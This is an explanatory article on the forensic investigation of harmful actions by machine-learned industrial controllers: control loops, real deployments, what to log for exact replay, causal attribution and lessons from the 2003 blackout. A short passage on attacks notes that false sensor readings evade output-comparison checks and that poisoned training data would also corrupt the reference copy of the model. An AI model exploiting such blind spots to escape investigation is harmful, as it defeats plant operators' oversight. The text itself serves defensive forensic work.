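# Investigating harmful decisions by machine-learned controllers in physical infrastructure

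## Machine-learned controllers and the questions an investigation asks

A machine-learned controller is software that sets or recommends control actions for physical equipment using a function fitted to data. Conventional controllers follow rules written by an engineer. Operators of data centres, chemical plants and gas plants already use machine-learned controllers. If one damages equipment, cuts off supply or hurts someone, investigators have to establish what it did and why, both to repair the fault and to determine who is responsible. They have long experience of doing this for conventional controllers, whose programs a person can read. A fitted function is mostly a large collection of numbers, and an engineer can learn very little from reading them.

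### The control loop

Every controller, learned or not, works inside a control loop. A sensor measures some property of the plant, the engineering term for the physical process being controlled. In a distillation column, for example, it might measure the liquid level. The controller uses the measurement to compute an action and sends it to an actuator, such as a valve, a pump or a circuit breaker. The sensor then measures the plant's response, and the loop repeats, anywhere from many times a second to once every few minutes.

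The simplest controllers apply a fixed rule: open the drain valve when the level passes 80%. The workhorse of industry is the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which adds together a response to the present error, a response to the error accumulated over time and a response to how fast the error is changing:

u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(t) dt + Kd · de(t)/dt

Here e(t) is the gap between the set point (the target value) and the measurement, u(t) is the output to the actuator, and the three K's are gains that an engineer chooses. If a loop like this opens a valve much too far, an investigator can calculate each term by hand from the measurements and the gains. That calculation gives both the size of the output and the reason for it, which may be that the accumulated-error term had been growing for an hour while the valve was stuck.

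A learned controller sits in the same place in the loop, but a training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets its parameters, which may number in the millions. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that cools Google's data centres. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions will affect future energy use, and the software picks the combination with the lowest predicted use that meets a set of safety constraints. The Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts its parameters to score higher. Its algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), learned on a simulator of the plant, as Yokogawa explains in *"A world's first" is now routine*. If a controller forecasts before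 it acts, investigators can compare the forecast with what the plant did after an accident, but a controller that maps readings straight to valve settings may not contain a forecast to check.

### The equipment around the controller

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, networks and devices that monitor and drive physical equipment. Engineers often sort it into levels using the Purdue model. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine government agencies, also follows this model. Sensors and actuators are at the bottom. Directly above them are programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that read the sensors and drive the pumps, valves and breakers. Supervisory systems, at the next level, give operators screens, alarms and a way to issue commands across a process. The supervisory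 system is usually a distributed control system (DCS) in a chemical plant and a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system on a grid or pipeline. The historian, a database above the supervisory systems, stores a plant's measurements over time, usually in compressed form.

Learned models can run at almost any of these levels. CISA notes that some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models. Google's cooling system computes its actions in the cloud, outside the data centre. An investigator may therefore find the sensor readings in an on-site historian and the model that acted on them on another company's servers.

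A safety system is a separate controller with its own logic and, in many plants, its own sensors. It detects dangerous conditions and forces the plant into a safe state whatever the ordinary controller commands. Yokogawa sells one alongside its main DCS that meets level 3 of the four safety integrity levels in the international standard IEC 61508. Plants also have interlocks, which are simpler rules that block a command while some condition holds, such as starting a pump while its outlet valve is shut. Because of these layers, the action the plant carried out can differ from the one a controller computed. If a valve slammed shut, the learned controller may have commanded it, or an interlock may have overruled a harmless command.

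### Adviser, target-setter, direct control

How far a learned controller can be responsible for harm depends on what stands between its output and the actuator. In most of the deployments that companies have described, the controller has one of three roles.

An adviser computes a recommendation, and a person decides whether to act on it. Google began this way in 2016, with a system that recommended cooling settings for operators to vet and apply. The operators told Google that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and by 2018 the company had moved to automatic control. Companies still launch advisory products. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) describes software launched in July to help operators of power and water plants resolve problems faster, but does not name a plant that uses it. After an accident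 involving an adviser, investigators need to know what the system recommended, what the operator saw on the screen and what the operator then typed in. A more cautious arrangement is "shadow mode", in which the controller reads live sensors and computes actions, but the software only logs them and compares them with those of the existing system. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for learned control of liquid cooling, includes shadow mode in its deployment plan.

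A target-setter chooses set points and leaves ordinary PID loops to reach them. Google's automatic cooling system is probably the best-known example. Every five minutes it takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors, computes actions and sends them to the data centre's local control system, which checks them against its own constraints and carries them out. Gamble and Gao write only of "actions", but the slow cycle and the intermediate local system suggest that these are set points, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, describes learned methods tuning cooling set points at the largest operators.

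The system's current status is uncertain. Data Centre Magazine (2026) described it in January as running, but the figure it gave, a 40% cut in cooling energy, is the one Google announced in 2016. Google's current page on its data centres, *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, reports efficiency for 2025 and does not mention AI-run cooling. Uptime Institute, an industry research body, found in August that operators increasingly use AI to optimise cooling, but warned that the reported savings are hard to compare (*AI cooling optimization*, 2026). Gamble and Gao reported average savings of around 30% in 2018, while Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, reported about 9% and 13% from live trials at two outside facilities.

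In the 2018 account, the improvement rose from 12% to around 30% over nine months as the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao credit the extra data, which implies that the controller was running a different model by the end of that period, and this change matters more to an investigator than the savings do.

In direct control, the learned controller sets a valve's position or a pump's speed without a PID loop. The longest-running public case is a butadiene purification column at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. Operators there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. They had tried and failed to automate the job with the DCS and with advanced process control, which typically uses a mathematical model of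 the plant to plan ahead.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the company introduced FKDPP. Engineers trained it on a simulator and reviewed its behaviour. For six months it only recommended settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted into the DCS by hand. Then, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, it controlled the column for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced formal adoption after almost a year of further operation. By 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years, with no model-related problems according to Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Sakura spoke at Yokogawa's own user conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage, so the account is not independent of the supplier. The safeguards are at least specific: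 rule-based limits on the AI's outputs, the existing alarms and interlocks, and a way for operators to switch back to the DCS at any time.

A larger installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October 2025 that several FKDPP agents were controlling the unit that strips acid gases from natural gas with an amine solvent. Cook (2025) reports that they cut amine and steam use by 10–15% and power use by about 5%. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* adds that the agents connect to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions, and that a detailed evaluation was still under way. The technique has since moved closer to being a standard product. Version R7.02 of Yokogawa's CENTUM control system, on sale since 19 November 2026, supports "AI control" and includes AI functions as standard,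 according to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026).

Recent news about AI in electricity grids is mostly about tools that advise operators. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Power generation has gone somewhat further. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) includes a real-world case of an "intelligent controller" for a gas turbine, which Dubai's utility DEWA and Siemens Energy developed in 2019. Utilities may well run other learned controllers without announcing them.

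### What happened, what the controller computed, and why

An investigation into any of these systems must answer three questions: what happened in the plant, what the controller received and computed, and why it computed that.

Investigators can learn much of what happened from plant measurements, alarm lists and the damaged equipment. To establish what the controller received and computed, they need the exact input values, the exact version of the model, and its output before and after any limits were applied. Versions change more often than outsiders might expect. At Yokkaichi, a new version of the control model came into use in April 2022, two months after the 35-day run, and staff later spoke of building another while keeping the current one as a backup.

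Finding the reason for an output is harder, even with conventional equipment. In *Forensic Investigation of Industrial Control Systems Using Deterministic Replay*, Walkup, Etigowni and colleagues point out that logs may show what occurred but "shed no light on why". For PLCs, they propose running the logged inputs through a clean copy of the control program and tracing which inputs influenced each output. This works well when an output depends on a handful of inputs through a few lines of logic. In a typical neural network, nearly every input has some influence on nearly every output, so the same trace would list nearly all the sensors.

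The column at Yokkaichi is a small example in which nothing went wrong. In Yokogawa's account, one of the plant's staff recalled that operators telephoned several times during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators could see the column level and the valve settings, so they knew what was happening and what the controller was putting out. An engineer could have listed the readings that went in. None of this would have explained why those readings produced those settings. ENEOS Materials had screened for this problem by sending the model back for more training when its behaviour was hard to explain. The controller still surprised the operators after that screening and six months of use as an adviser.

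Suppose the column had flooded on one of those nights. The simulator might have misrepresented how the column behaves in cold weather. The training score might have given heat recovery too much weight relative to keeping the level steady. Or one reading might have been unlike anything in the training data, leaving the model's output more or less arbitrary. Any of these faults could produce the same valve settings from the same readings, but the first calls for a better simulator, the second for a different score, and the third for a check on the inputs.

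A physical explanation of why a controller's action worked does not establish what the controller learned. Google's operators were also surprised by their system, and one of them, Dan Fuenffinger, remarked that it had learned to take advantage of winter conditions to produce colder water than usual, which reduces the energy that cooling requires. That explains why the action saved energy, but not whether the networks had captured this relation or some other pattern that happens to coincide with winter. The difference would show only in conditions where the two no longer coincided.

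### Accident or attack

An accident is harm that nobody intended. For example, a sensor drifts out of calibration, a retrained model performs badly with a new feedstock, or someone enters the wrong limit. In an attack, someone deliberately interferes, for example by feeding the controller false readings, altering the model or issuing commands under a stolen login. Investigators often cannot tell at first which has happened, because both can leave the same traces. A level reading that stays flat for twenty minutes could come from a failed transmitter or from an intruder holding the value still. A model file with an unexpected date could be the result of sabotage or of an engineer's unrecorded update. CISA lists manipulation, poor data and model drift as separate risks, but it includes loss of safety and loss of availability among the effects of all three.

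False readings are especially hard to investigate because the controller can respond to them exactly as its designers intended. Walkup and colleagues tested their method, which compares a controller's outputs with what its program should have produced, on a real PLC connected to a simulated chemical process. It detected every attack that made the two differ, with a false alarm rate of 0.3% or less. But when an attacker tampers only with the incoming data, the comparison will generally show normal operation. The investigator then has to start from another clue, such as a strange network address or an implausible reading, and trace its influence.

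Learned controllers make the distinction harder to draw. Operators at Yokkaichi and at Google saw unfamiliar moves from controllers that were working properly, so an odd action is weaker evidence of tampering than it would be from a PID loop. A clean copy of the control program is also less dependable as a reference. Walkup and colleagues assume that investigators can obtain a trustworthy one, which is reasonable for code that an engineer can read and approve. But if someone has planted bad examples in the training data, the official copy of the model contains the same damage and will match the running one.

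The plant may keep running during an investigation, because shutting down its control system may be impossible or very expensive, and a running system may keep overwriting its own records. It is therefore safer to save login records, network traffic and the running model file along with the process measurements from the start, while the case could still belong to either the safety engineers or the police.

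## What must be recorded to recompute a decision

Replay, which Walkup and colleagues applied to PLCs, can also recompute a learned controller's action, but only if the plant saved everything that influenced that action. This includes much more than the sensor readings.

An invented accident shows what each record is for. A pump draws water from a 90,000-litre tank, and a learned controller sets its speed once a second from 300 readings. Water flows into the tank at 60 litres a second, and the pump removes one litre a second for every percentage point of speed. At 03:00, when the tank is 40% full, the level transmitter stops sending. The controller runs the pump at 75%, the highest speed its limits allow, for nearly all of the next 40 minutes. At 03:40 the tank is empty, and the pump runs dry, which destroys its seals.

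### One control step as a formula

This formula describes a single step of a learned controller:

a(t) = L( f( P(r(t)), s(t), θ, ξ(t); E ), o(t) )

Here r(t) is the set of raw readings, and P is the code that prepares them, for example by scaling them or filling gaps. The fitted function f has learned parameters θ. The controller state, s(t), is everything the controller carries over from the previous step. Any random numbers the controller draws are ξ(t), and E is the execution environment, meaning the processor, numerical libraries, compiler and settings. L applies the limits and any override o(t) from an operator or an interlock. The result, a(t), is the command sent to the actuator. The same step produces the next state, s(t+1).

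*Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control* (You, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for simulated eye surgery that was built as a chain of this kind, with the value logged at every link. The researchers recomputed 96,350 commands from the logged inputs and the archived model and settings, using the logged intermediate values only for comparison. Every command matched exactly. The simulator was deterministic and had no real sensors or motors, so a plant would be a harder test.

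To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that during the accident the network's output comes down to a sum of three terms:

proposed speed = 0.5 × level + 0.4 × previous speed + 0.5 × average inflow over the past hour

At 03:30:00 the controller used a level of 40%, a previous speed of 70% and an average inflow of 60 litres a second. Its proposal was 20 + 28 + 30 = 78%, which the limiter cut to 75%. If the record is complete, a replay returns the same two percentages.

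### Inputs, as the controller received them

The true level at 03:30 was about 10%. The preparation code had filled the gap with the last good reading, so the controller worked with 40%.

Suppose the transmitter recovers at 03:40 and reports zero. Someone who later checks the historian may see a straight line across the gap, from 40% at 03:00 to 0% at 03:40, and read the level at 03:30 as 10%. A replay with that figure gives 5 + 28 + 30 = 63%. The interpolated level is closer to the truth than 40%, but it depends on a reading that did not exist until 03:40. The log contains a command of 75%, so an investigator who trusts the replay could easily suspect tampering.

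Input retention therefore means keeping the exact values the controller received, including the ones its own code filled in. If a technician recalibrates a sensor after the accident and updates the conversion table, the old raw signal will convert to a different level. So the plant has to archive the raw values, the preparation code, and the constants that the code used on the night of the accident.

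Investigators need time stamps to tell which values belong together. A reading that arrives just after the controller has computed its action belongs to the next step, regardless of when it was measured. Clocks on different machines also drift. If the log of pump speeds is one second out, a replay of 03:30:00 might use the previous speed from a second too early, which was 50%, and return 20 + 20 + 30 = 70%. Code that reads the clock, perhaps to apply a night tariff, will also get a different time during the replay. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) prevents this by requiring such code to take the time from the logged event instead.

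### Controller state

Now suppose the plant kept all the inputs, including the filled-in level, but not the state. The investigators start the archived controller in a fresh process, where the previous speed and the average inflow are both zero. The replay returns 20 + 0 + 0 = 20%. At that speed the tank would have been filling. The controller seems to have worked correctly, so the investigators suspect the limiter, the drive or an intruder instead.

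Investigators can sometimes rebuild a missing state by starting the replay earlier. An error in the previous speed shrinks to 0.4 of its size at each step of the pump's sum, so it is negligible after ten seconds. Rebuilding the hourly average takes an hour of readings. A recurrent network, which carries a set of learned memory values from step to step, may need every input since its last restart, and nobody can tell from the outside how quickly the effect of earlier inputs fades.

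Engineers at a plant can check in advance whether they are saving enough to recompute a decision. *Transfiver* (2026), which describes an AI system with a memory that people can edit, gives a test: save the parameters and the state, restore them in a fresh process, supply the same next input under matched randomness, and compare the next state and the output with those of the original process. The pump's controller would fail at its first step after being restored if its engineers had forgotten to save the previous speed. The test takes little effort and also reveals state that engineers may overlook, such as the last good reading inside the preparation code.

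### Parameters, random draws and execution environment

Learned parameters change whenever staff retrain the model. If they retrain the pump's network after the accident, so that it multiplies average inflow by 0.3 instead of 0.5, a replay with the retrained version gives 20 + 28 + 18 = 66%. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) argue in *Contestable Black Boxes* that when people dispute a decision made by an algorithm that adapts, reviewers should examine the version in use at the time of the decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one display name may refer to several model versions, so it is safer to log a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents of the model file.

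Many controllers draw no random numbers once training is over. Those that still explore add a small random change to their actions to learn from the result. If the pump's controller had added 4 points at 03:30:00, its proposal would have been 82%, and a replay without that draw would be off by 4 points with no visible cause. The plant can log the draw itself or the seed, the number from which a program generates its whole random sequence. A seed takes less space, but it works only if the replay makes exactly the same draws in the same order. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, asks developers of non-deterministic models to store the model's intermediate values if reproducibility requires it. The developers can then evaluate whether logging the seeds would have been enough.

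The execution environment can affect the result because computers round their arithmetic, and different processors or libraries may add the same numbers in a different order. The differences are usually tiny, but they matter when an output is close to a threshold. If a rule starts a standby pump at a proposal of 78%, the pump starts at 78.00000% but not at 77.99999%. Poretschkin and colleagues ask for the exact versions of all software libraries. A plant would also benefit from keeping a working copy of the installed software, since suppliers withdraw old versions.

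### Limits, overrides and the actuator

The pump's limiter reduced the model's proposal of 78% to 75%. It would also have reduced a proposal of 90% to 75%, so a replay with the wrong model could still match the final command. The log therefore needs to record the model's proposal as well as the final command.

To measure how much the intermediate values help, You et al. planted 2,496 artificial faults in their logs, each breaking one rule of the chain, and tried to identify the broken rule. They could locate none of the faults from the outcome of the operation alone, 44.2% with the final action, and all of them with the full trace. The trace was built to expose faults of this kind, so the 100% is less impressive than it looks, but the 44.2% suggests that investigators would miss many faults if logs held only final commands.

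The limiting code, which restricts and converts the network's output, also has to be archived, with its settings. In the same work, one frozen network completed 12% of the simulated operations on its own and 90% after the researchers added this code. An archive of the network alone would therefore not be enough to recompute that controller's decisions.

Overrides affect later steps as well as the one they block. Shortly before 03:30 an operator heard a noise, slowed the pump to 50% by hand and then returned it to automatic control. In the first second afterwards, the controller took 50% as its previous speed and proposed 20 + 20 + 30 = 70%. Without a record of the override, an investigator would assume the pump had been at 75% throughout and calculate 80%, cut to 75%. The plant should log who intervened and when, what value they set, and whether the controller's memory was updated with the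 pump's real speed during the override.

The last link is the actuator. A drive in local mode does not respond to the controller, and a worn valve may stop halfway. Only a separate measurement, such as shaft speed, can show what the equipment did. The simulator used by You and colleagues moves the needle exactly as commanded, so their study did not test this link.

### What the record costs

For the pump, recording 300 four-byte inputs every second takes about 104 MB a day, and the other records add little.

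| Record | When the plant saves it | Size for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| 300 raw inputs | every second | 104 MB a day |
| Time of the step | every second | 0.7 MB a day |
| Controller state (two numbers) | every second | 0.7 MB a day |
| Proposed speed, command, measured speed | every second | 1.0 MB a day |
| Random draw, if there is one | every second | 0.3 MB a day |
| Filled-in values, overrides, changed limits | when they occur | very small |
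| Model version, with preparation and limiting code | at every change | about 4 MB for a million parameters |
| Execution environment | at every change | one copy of the installed software |

The total is about 106 MB a day, or 39 GB a year, which fits on an ordinary memory card. Recording a separate eight-byte arrival time for every input would add another 207 MB a day, which is still practical. The state of a recurrent network is larger. You and colleagues tested one with 128 memory values, which would take up 44 MB a day at one step a second.

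One colour video camera with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and 30 frames a second produces 187 MB of uncompressed data every second, or 16 TB a day, about 155,000 times as much as the pump's inputs. Ordinary compression at 5 megabits a second reduces this to 54 GB a day, but it discards detail, so a replay would feed the controller slightly different pixels from those it originally received. If the controller works from the compressed stream, the plant can reproduce its inputs exactly by keeping that stream and the decoder.

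Engineers could also keep only the reduced picture that the network uses. At 224 by 224 pixels and ten frames a second, this takes 130 GB a day. Investigators could then replay the network exactly, but they could not detect a mistake in the code that shrank the picture. Or engineers could hold the last ten minutes of full video, about 112 GB, and save it when an alarm sounds. In the pump accident, the transmitter failed 40 minutes before the damage, so a ten-minute buffer would have missed the start.

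### Controllers that keep learning

Some controllers keep adjusting their parameters in service, for good engineering reasons. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, points out that a network changes the plant's behaviour once it takes control, and so operates in conditions that differ from its training data. In simulations of a nonlinear oscillator, a fixed network drifted away from the intended path, while one that kept learning within bounds did not. But continued learning means that the parameters θ change over time, as θ(t), so an investigator may have to deal with a different model version at every step.

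One simple method is to save the parameters after every update. If the pump's network has a million parameters and updates them every second, these snapshots take up 346 GB a day. Hourly snapshots take up only 96 MB a day, but investigators must then recompute up to 3,600 updates to recover the parameters at a given moment.

Recomputing an update is harder than recomputing an action. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a language model whose developers designed its training so that others could audit it, needed reproducible arithmetic and the same data in the same order. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which replays training to remove the influence of particular data, fixes the random seeds, the software settings and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The paper describes these as choices to make beforehand, because developers who did not keep the plan and suitable checkpoints generally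 cannot get an exact replay later. Errors also carry forward, so a rounding difference at 03:00:01 may have grown by 03:30.

Hourly snapshots let investigators check the log of updates to the controller. Applying the logged updates to the 03:00 snapshot should reproduce the 04:00 snapshot exactly. If it does, investigators can be fairly confident about every version in between. At Yokkaichi, ENEOS Materials avoided the need to reconstruct versions this way because staff put new versions of the control model into use at distinct times.

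### Language-model agents

The same formula applies to a language-model agent, a program in which a language model calls tools, such as a database query, and uses the results to decide what to do next. The inputs are the prompt and the tool results, and the state is the conversation so far and any stored memory. The random draws come from sampling, the step in which the software picks each word from a range of likely ones.

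Tool results are easy to neglect. If an agent supervising the pump had looked up the level, the log would need to include the 40% it received, not just the fact that it made a query. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, tested a recorder that plays back a model's stored answers. The replay made no live model calls in any of the ten test scenarios, but only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion, because the software did not also play back the tools' answers.

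The settings recorded in a log can be wrong. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs of agents on invented office tasks at IBM. For one supplier's models, the log listed a temperature of zero, the setting that makes sampling least random, when the software had not sent a temperature. The software also inserted a default decision whenever it could not read the model's answer, and the logs did not mark which decisions were defaults. An investigator would have attributed decisions to the model that the software may have inserted.

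Khatchadourian also found that an agent can reach the same decision through different steps. One agent reached the same decision in every trial on 84% of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In a control room, an agent might repeat a decision but skip the call that alerts a supervisor.

Even a true temperature of zero and a fixed seed do not guarantee the same answer. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) explains that a server processes several users' requests in a batch, and that the batch's size can alter the arithmetic. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore lists the batch among the things to record, along with the exact bytes of the prompt, the model's hash, the software versions and the arrangement of the processors. This list is a minimum and does not guarantee an identical result. A plant that rents a model over the internet could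 not collect most of these items, and the supplier may change the model without notice.

In that case the plant can still store the model's answers and play them back, as Nakajima's software does. This tests everything around the model, including the code that turned its answer into a command, but not whether the model would have given that answer. Asking the model afterwards why it acted is no use either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats that as a different operation from replay, since the model would be inventing an explanation after the event.

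### Three kinds of replay

A single-step replay recomputes one action from the records above. Investigators can extend it through the night, step by step, by feeding in the recorded inputs and carrying the state forward. This works while the recomputed commands match the logged ones. Once they differ, the plant would no longer have returned the recorded readings. For this reason, Nakajima has a strict mode that compares the replay with the log event by event and reports the first difference.

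In a replay of the whole loop, the recomputed action affects the next reading, so the replay needs a plant model, which simulates how the equipment responds. The pump's model is one line of arithmetic, in which the tank each second gains 60 litres and loses one litre for each point of speed. Real plant models are much less certain, especially in the abnormal conditions that precede an accident. An engineer may have fitted one to years of data that include no readings from a nearly empty tank.

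In a what-if replay, investigators change one thing and hold everything else fixed, including the random draws. Suppose they give the controller the true level of 10% from 03:30:00 onwards. If they replay a single step, the controller returns a pump speed of 63% instead of 75%. The pump would still remove 3 litres a second more than flowed in, so this replay alone would suggest that the false reading sped up the accident but didn't cause it. If they replay the whole loop, the lower speed becomes the next step's previous speed, so the controller then proposes 60.2% and 59.1%. The level starts to rise within three seconds and eventually settles at 12%, so the pump survives.

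That conclusion depends on the plant model, so investigators should vary the model to see whether the conclusion holds. If the pump moved 5% more water than assumed, the level would settle at about 8.6%, and the pump would still survive.

Every what-if replay must be disconnected from the real equipment. In *DNative-Twin* (2026), a design for reviewing agents' decisions, for example, the copy that reruns a purchase request has no authority to place an order. Investigators should also repeat each replay with nothing changed. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* argues that if the unchanged runs differ from each other by two points, nobody may report a one-point difference as an effect. In a similar check by You and colleagues, switching off an active rule changed the command in the predicted direction in all 1,996 cases, and switching off an inactive rule changed nothing in 3,139 cases.

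### Which decision caused the harm

The what-if replay of the pump is an example of the but-for test used by courts, under which an action caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The pump would have survived without the filled-in reading, so the reading was a cause.

The but-for test easily fails when two controllers interact. Suppose the same tank has a second pump, whose own learned controller does not measure the level and only keeps the total outflow at 75 litres a second. The first pump was delivering all 75, so the second stayed off. If the first had slowed to 58%, the second would have supplied the other 17 litres, and the tank would still have run dry at 03:40. By this test, the first controller did not cause the accident. Neither did the second, because its pump never ran and switching it on would only have emptied the tank sooner.

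Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more careful test for actual causation, the question of what caused one particular event. The version in Halpern (2015), *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, has three conditions. The supposed cause X = x and the outcome φ must both have happened. There must be some set of other variables W which, if held at the values w that they really had, makes the outcome depend on X:

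[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

The condition is that φ would not have occurred if X had taken a different value x′ while W kept its actual value. Finally, X must contain nothing unnecessary. In the two-pump example, the second pump was off. If it had stayed off and the first had run more slowly, the tank would not have run dry, so the first controller's speed was a cause. If each pump had been running fast enough to empty the tank on its own, the two actions together would be the cause under this definition, and each would be part of it.

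Control loops consist of feedback, which Halpern's models do not allow. Engineers can still use the models by treating the level and speed at each moment as separate variables, so that the level at 03:30:00 affects the speed at 03:30:00, which affects the level at 03:30:01.

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extends this work to several decision-makers who act in sequence, each with limited information, and shows that Halpern's definition can also mislead. In the paper's example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. If the assassin's choice is held fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death. But if the bodyguard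 had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water instead.

Their own definition takes account of each agent's information state, meaning what it had observed and remembered when it acted. It starts from a minimal group of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome. An action in that group is part of the cause only if its agent would have had the same information in the changed version of events. Otherwise it is a background condition. If each controller's behaviour that night counts as one action, the group is "first pump fast, second pump off". With the first pump slow, the second controller would have measured a lower flow, so its inactivity is a background condition, and the cause is that the first controller ran its pump fast.

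An information state is roughly the formula's inputs and controller state. To apply the test, investigators must work out what the second controller would have done, so they need these records for it too, along with its model version. A plant that logs a controller only when it moves something would not have these records for a controller that took no action.

Some methods also calculate a degree of responsibility. An established method by Hana Chockler and Halpern divides the number of an agent's actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and background. The first controller gets 1/2 and the second gets 0. If one controller had run both pumps, it would still get only 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that an agent should not lower its responsibility by being ready to cause the same harm another way, and their method gives that single controller 1. In their experiments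 with a card game, correcting the flaws they identified in older definitions of cause changed the agents' responsibility by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the method.

These figures seem to depend too much on the definition to settle who should pay for a pump. Halpern concedes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is right, and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's definition. An investigator can still report in which what-if replays the damage did not occur and what each replay held fixed, so that readers can apply another definition if they prefer.

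The number of possible replays is a more practical obstacle. Two controllers that act every second for 40 minutes take 4,800 actions, and any combination of them might be the cause. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising combinations first. Investigators can also reduce the number of combinations by grouping actions, such as by treating the second controller's 2,400 decisions to stay off as one.

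## Blackout investigations and the recording rules they produced

Grid disturbances are good evidence of how missing records hinder investigations, because the investigators of several large disturbances wrote down what they could not establish and why. Engineers had written the control software, so nobody had to interpret a neural network. But the investigators often could not inspect the software themselves and depended on its supplier, as they probably would with a learned controller.

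### Three types of grid record

Large parts of a grid can fail within seconds, but ordinary control-room data may arrive only every few seconds. That is too slow to show how the failure spread, so power engineers rely on three faster types of record.

A sequence-of-events record is a time-stamped list of state changes, such as a circuit breaker opening. A fault recording captures voltage and current thousands of times a second, but only for a short time around a trigger such as a sudden drop in voltage. A dynamic disturbance recording samples less often but runs continuously, so it can show slower changes, such as power swinging back and forth between two regions. If lightning strikes a line, the fault recording shows the short circuit, the sequence-of-events record lists the breakers that opened, and the dynamic disturbance recording shows whether the rest of the grid settled afterwards.

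Investigators need synchronized clocks to combine records from different places. Breakers hundreds of kilometres apart can open within a fraction of a second of each other. If the clock at the substation where the first breaker opened is two seconds fast, its log may show that breaker opening after the ones it set off, and an investigator could mistake the cause for a consequence.

The usual way to keep recorders' clocks in agreement is to put a GPS receiver at each one, since the satellites also broadcast the time. Without GPS, investigators can sometimes line up two recordings by an event that appears in both, such as a dip in frequency, but a log that lists only breaker openings may contain no shared event.

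### The North American blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit parts of the United States and Ontario where about 50 million people lived. It began in Ohio, where three high-voltage lines owned by the utility FirstEnergy sagged into trees and tripped (disconnected automatically). In the last stage, lines tripped across Michigan, and Ohio's grid separated from Pennsylvania's, all in under three seconds starting at 16:10:36.

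The two governments set up the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, whose *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how it gathered evidence. Investigators began interviewing control-room staff on 19 August. On 22 and 26 August the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry's reliability body, asked for control-system logs, alarm logs, fault recordings and records of every line and generator that had tripped. The collection grew to more than 10,000 files.

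Many sites had recorders with clocks, but nobody had synchronised the clocks to a common standard, so investigators had to work through thousands of items to find the order of events. The Task Force believed that wider use of synchronised recorders, which were not expensive even then, would have made this work significantly faster and easier.

The investigators asked control areas, the organisations that balance supply and demand in one part of the grid, for data about independently owned power stations. Often the control area had not recorded whether a station was running or how much it was producing. Some operators said that the data they did have was commercially sensitive. The US Secretary of Energy had legal powers to collect information, but the Task Force could not compel anyone in Canada to hand over evidence.

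The Task Force recommended that regulators require GPS-synchronised recorders at every kind of facility whose data investigators might need. It also wanted companies to keep data from automation systems for a minimum period.

#### The alarm failure at FirstEnergy

FirstEnergy's operators did not react to the first line failures because their alarm software had stopped working without warning. The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The same software wrote the alarm log, so the log ended just before the events investigators most needed it to cover. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility called about a FirstEnergy line that had tripped and reconnected, but FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry for the trip. The rest of the control system was still sending measurements to neighbouring organisations, so copies of much of the data survived.

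The server that ran the alarm software failed at 14:41. A backup server took over the program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. At 15:08 the IT staff restarted the first server. Its diagnostics showed every expected process running, but the alarms remained frozen. While both servers were down, the charts on the control-room wall kept scrolling with their pens fixed at the last valid measurement, much as the hypothetical pump controller kept using its last good reading.

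The fault was in the program's state, so a fresh copy would have shown no problem. FirstEnergy and its supplier concluded late that day that only a full system restart would have cleared the fault.

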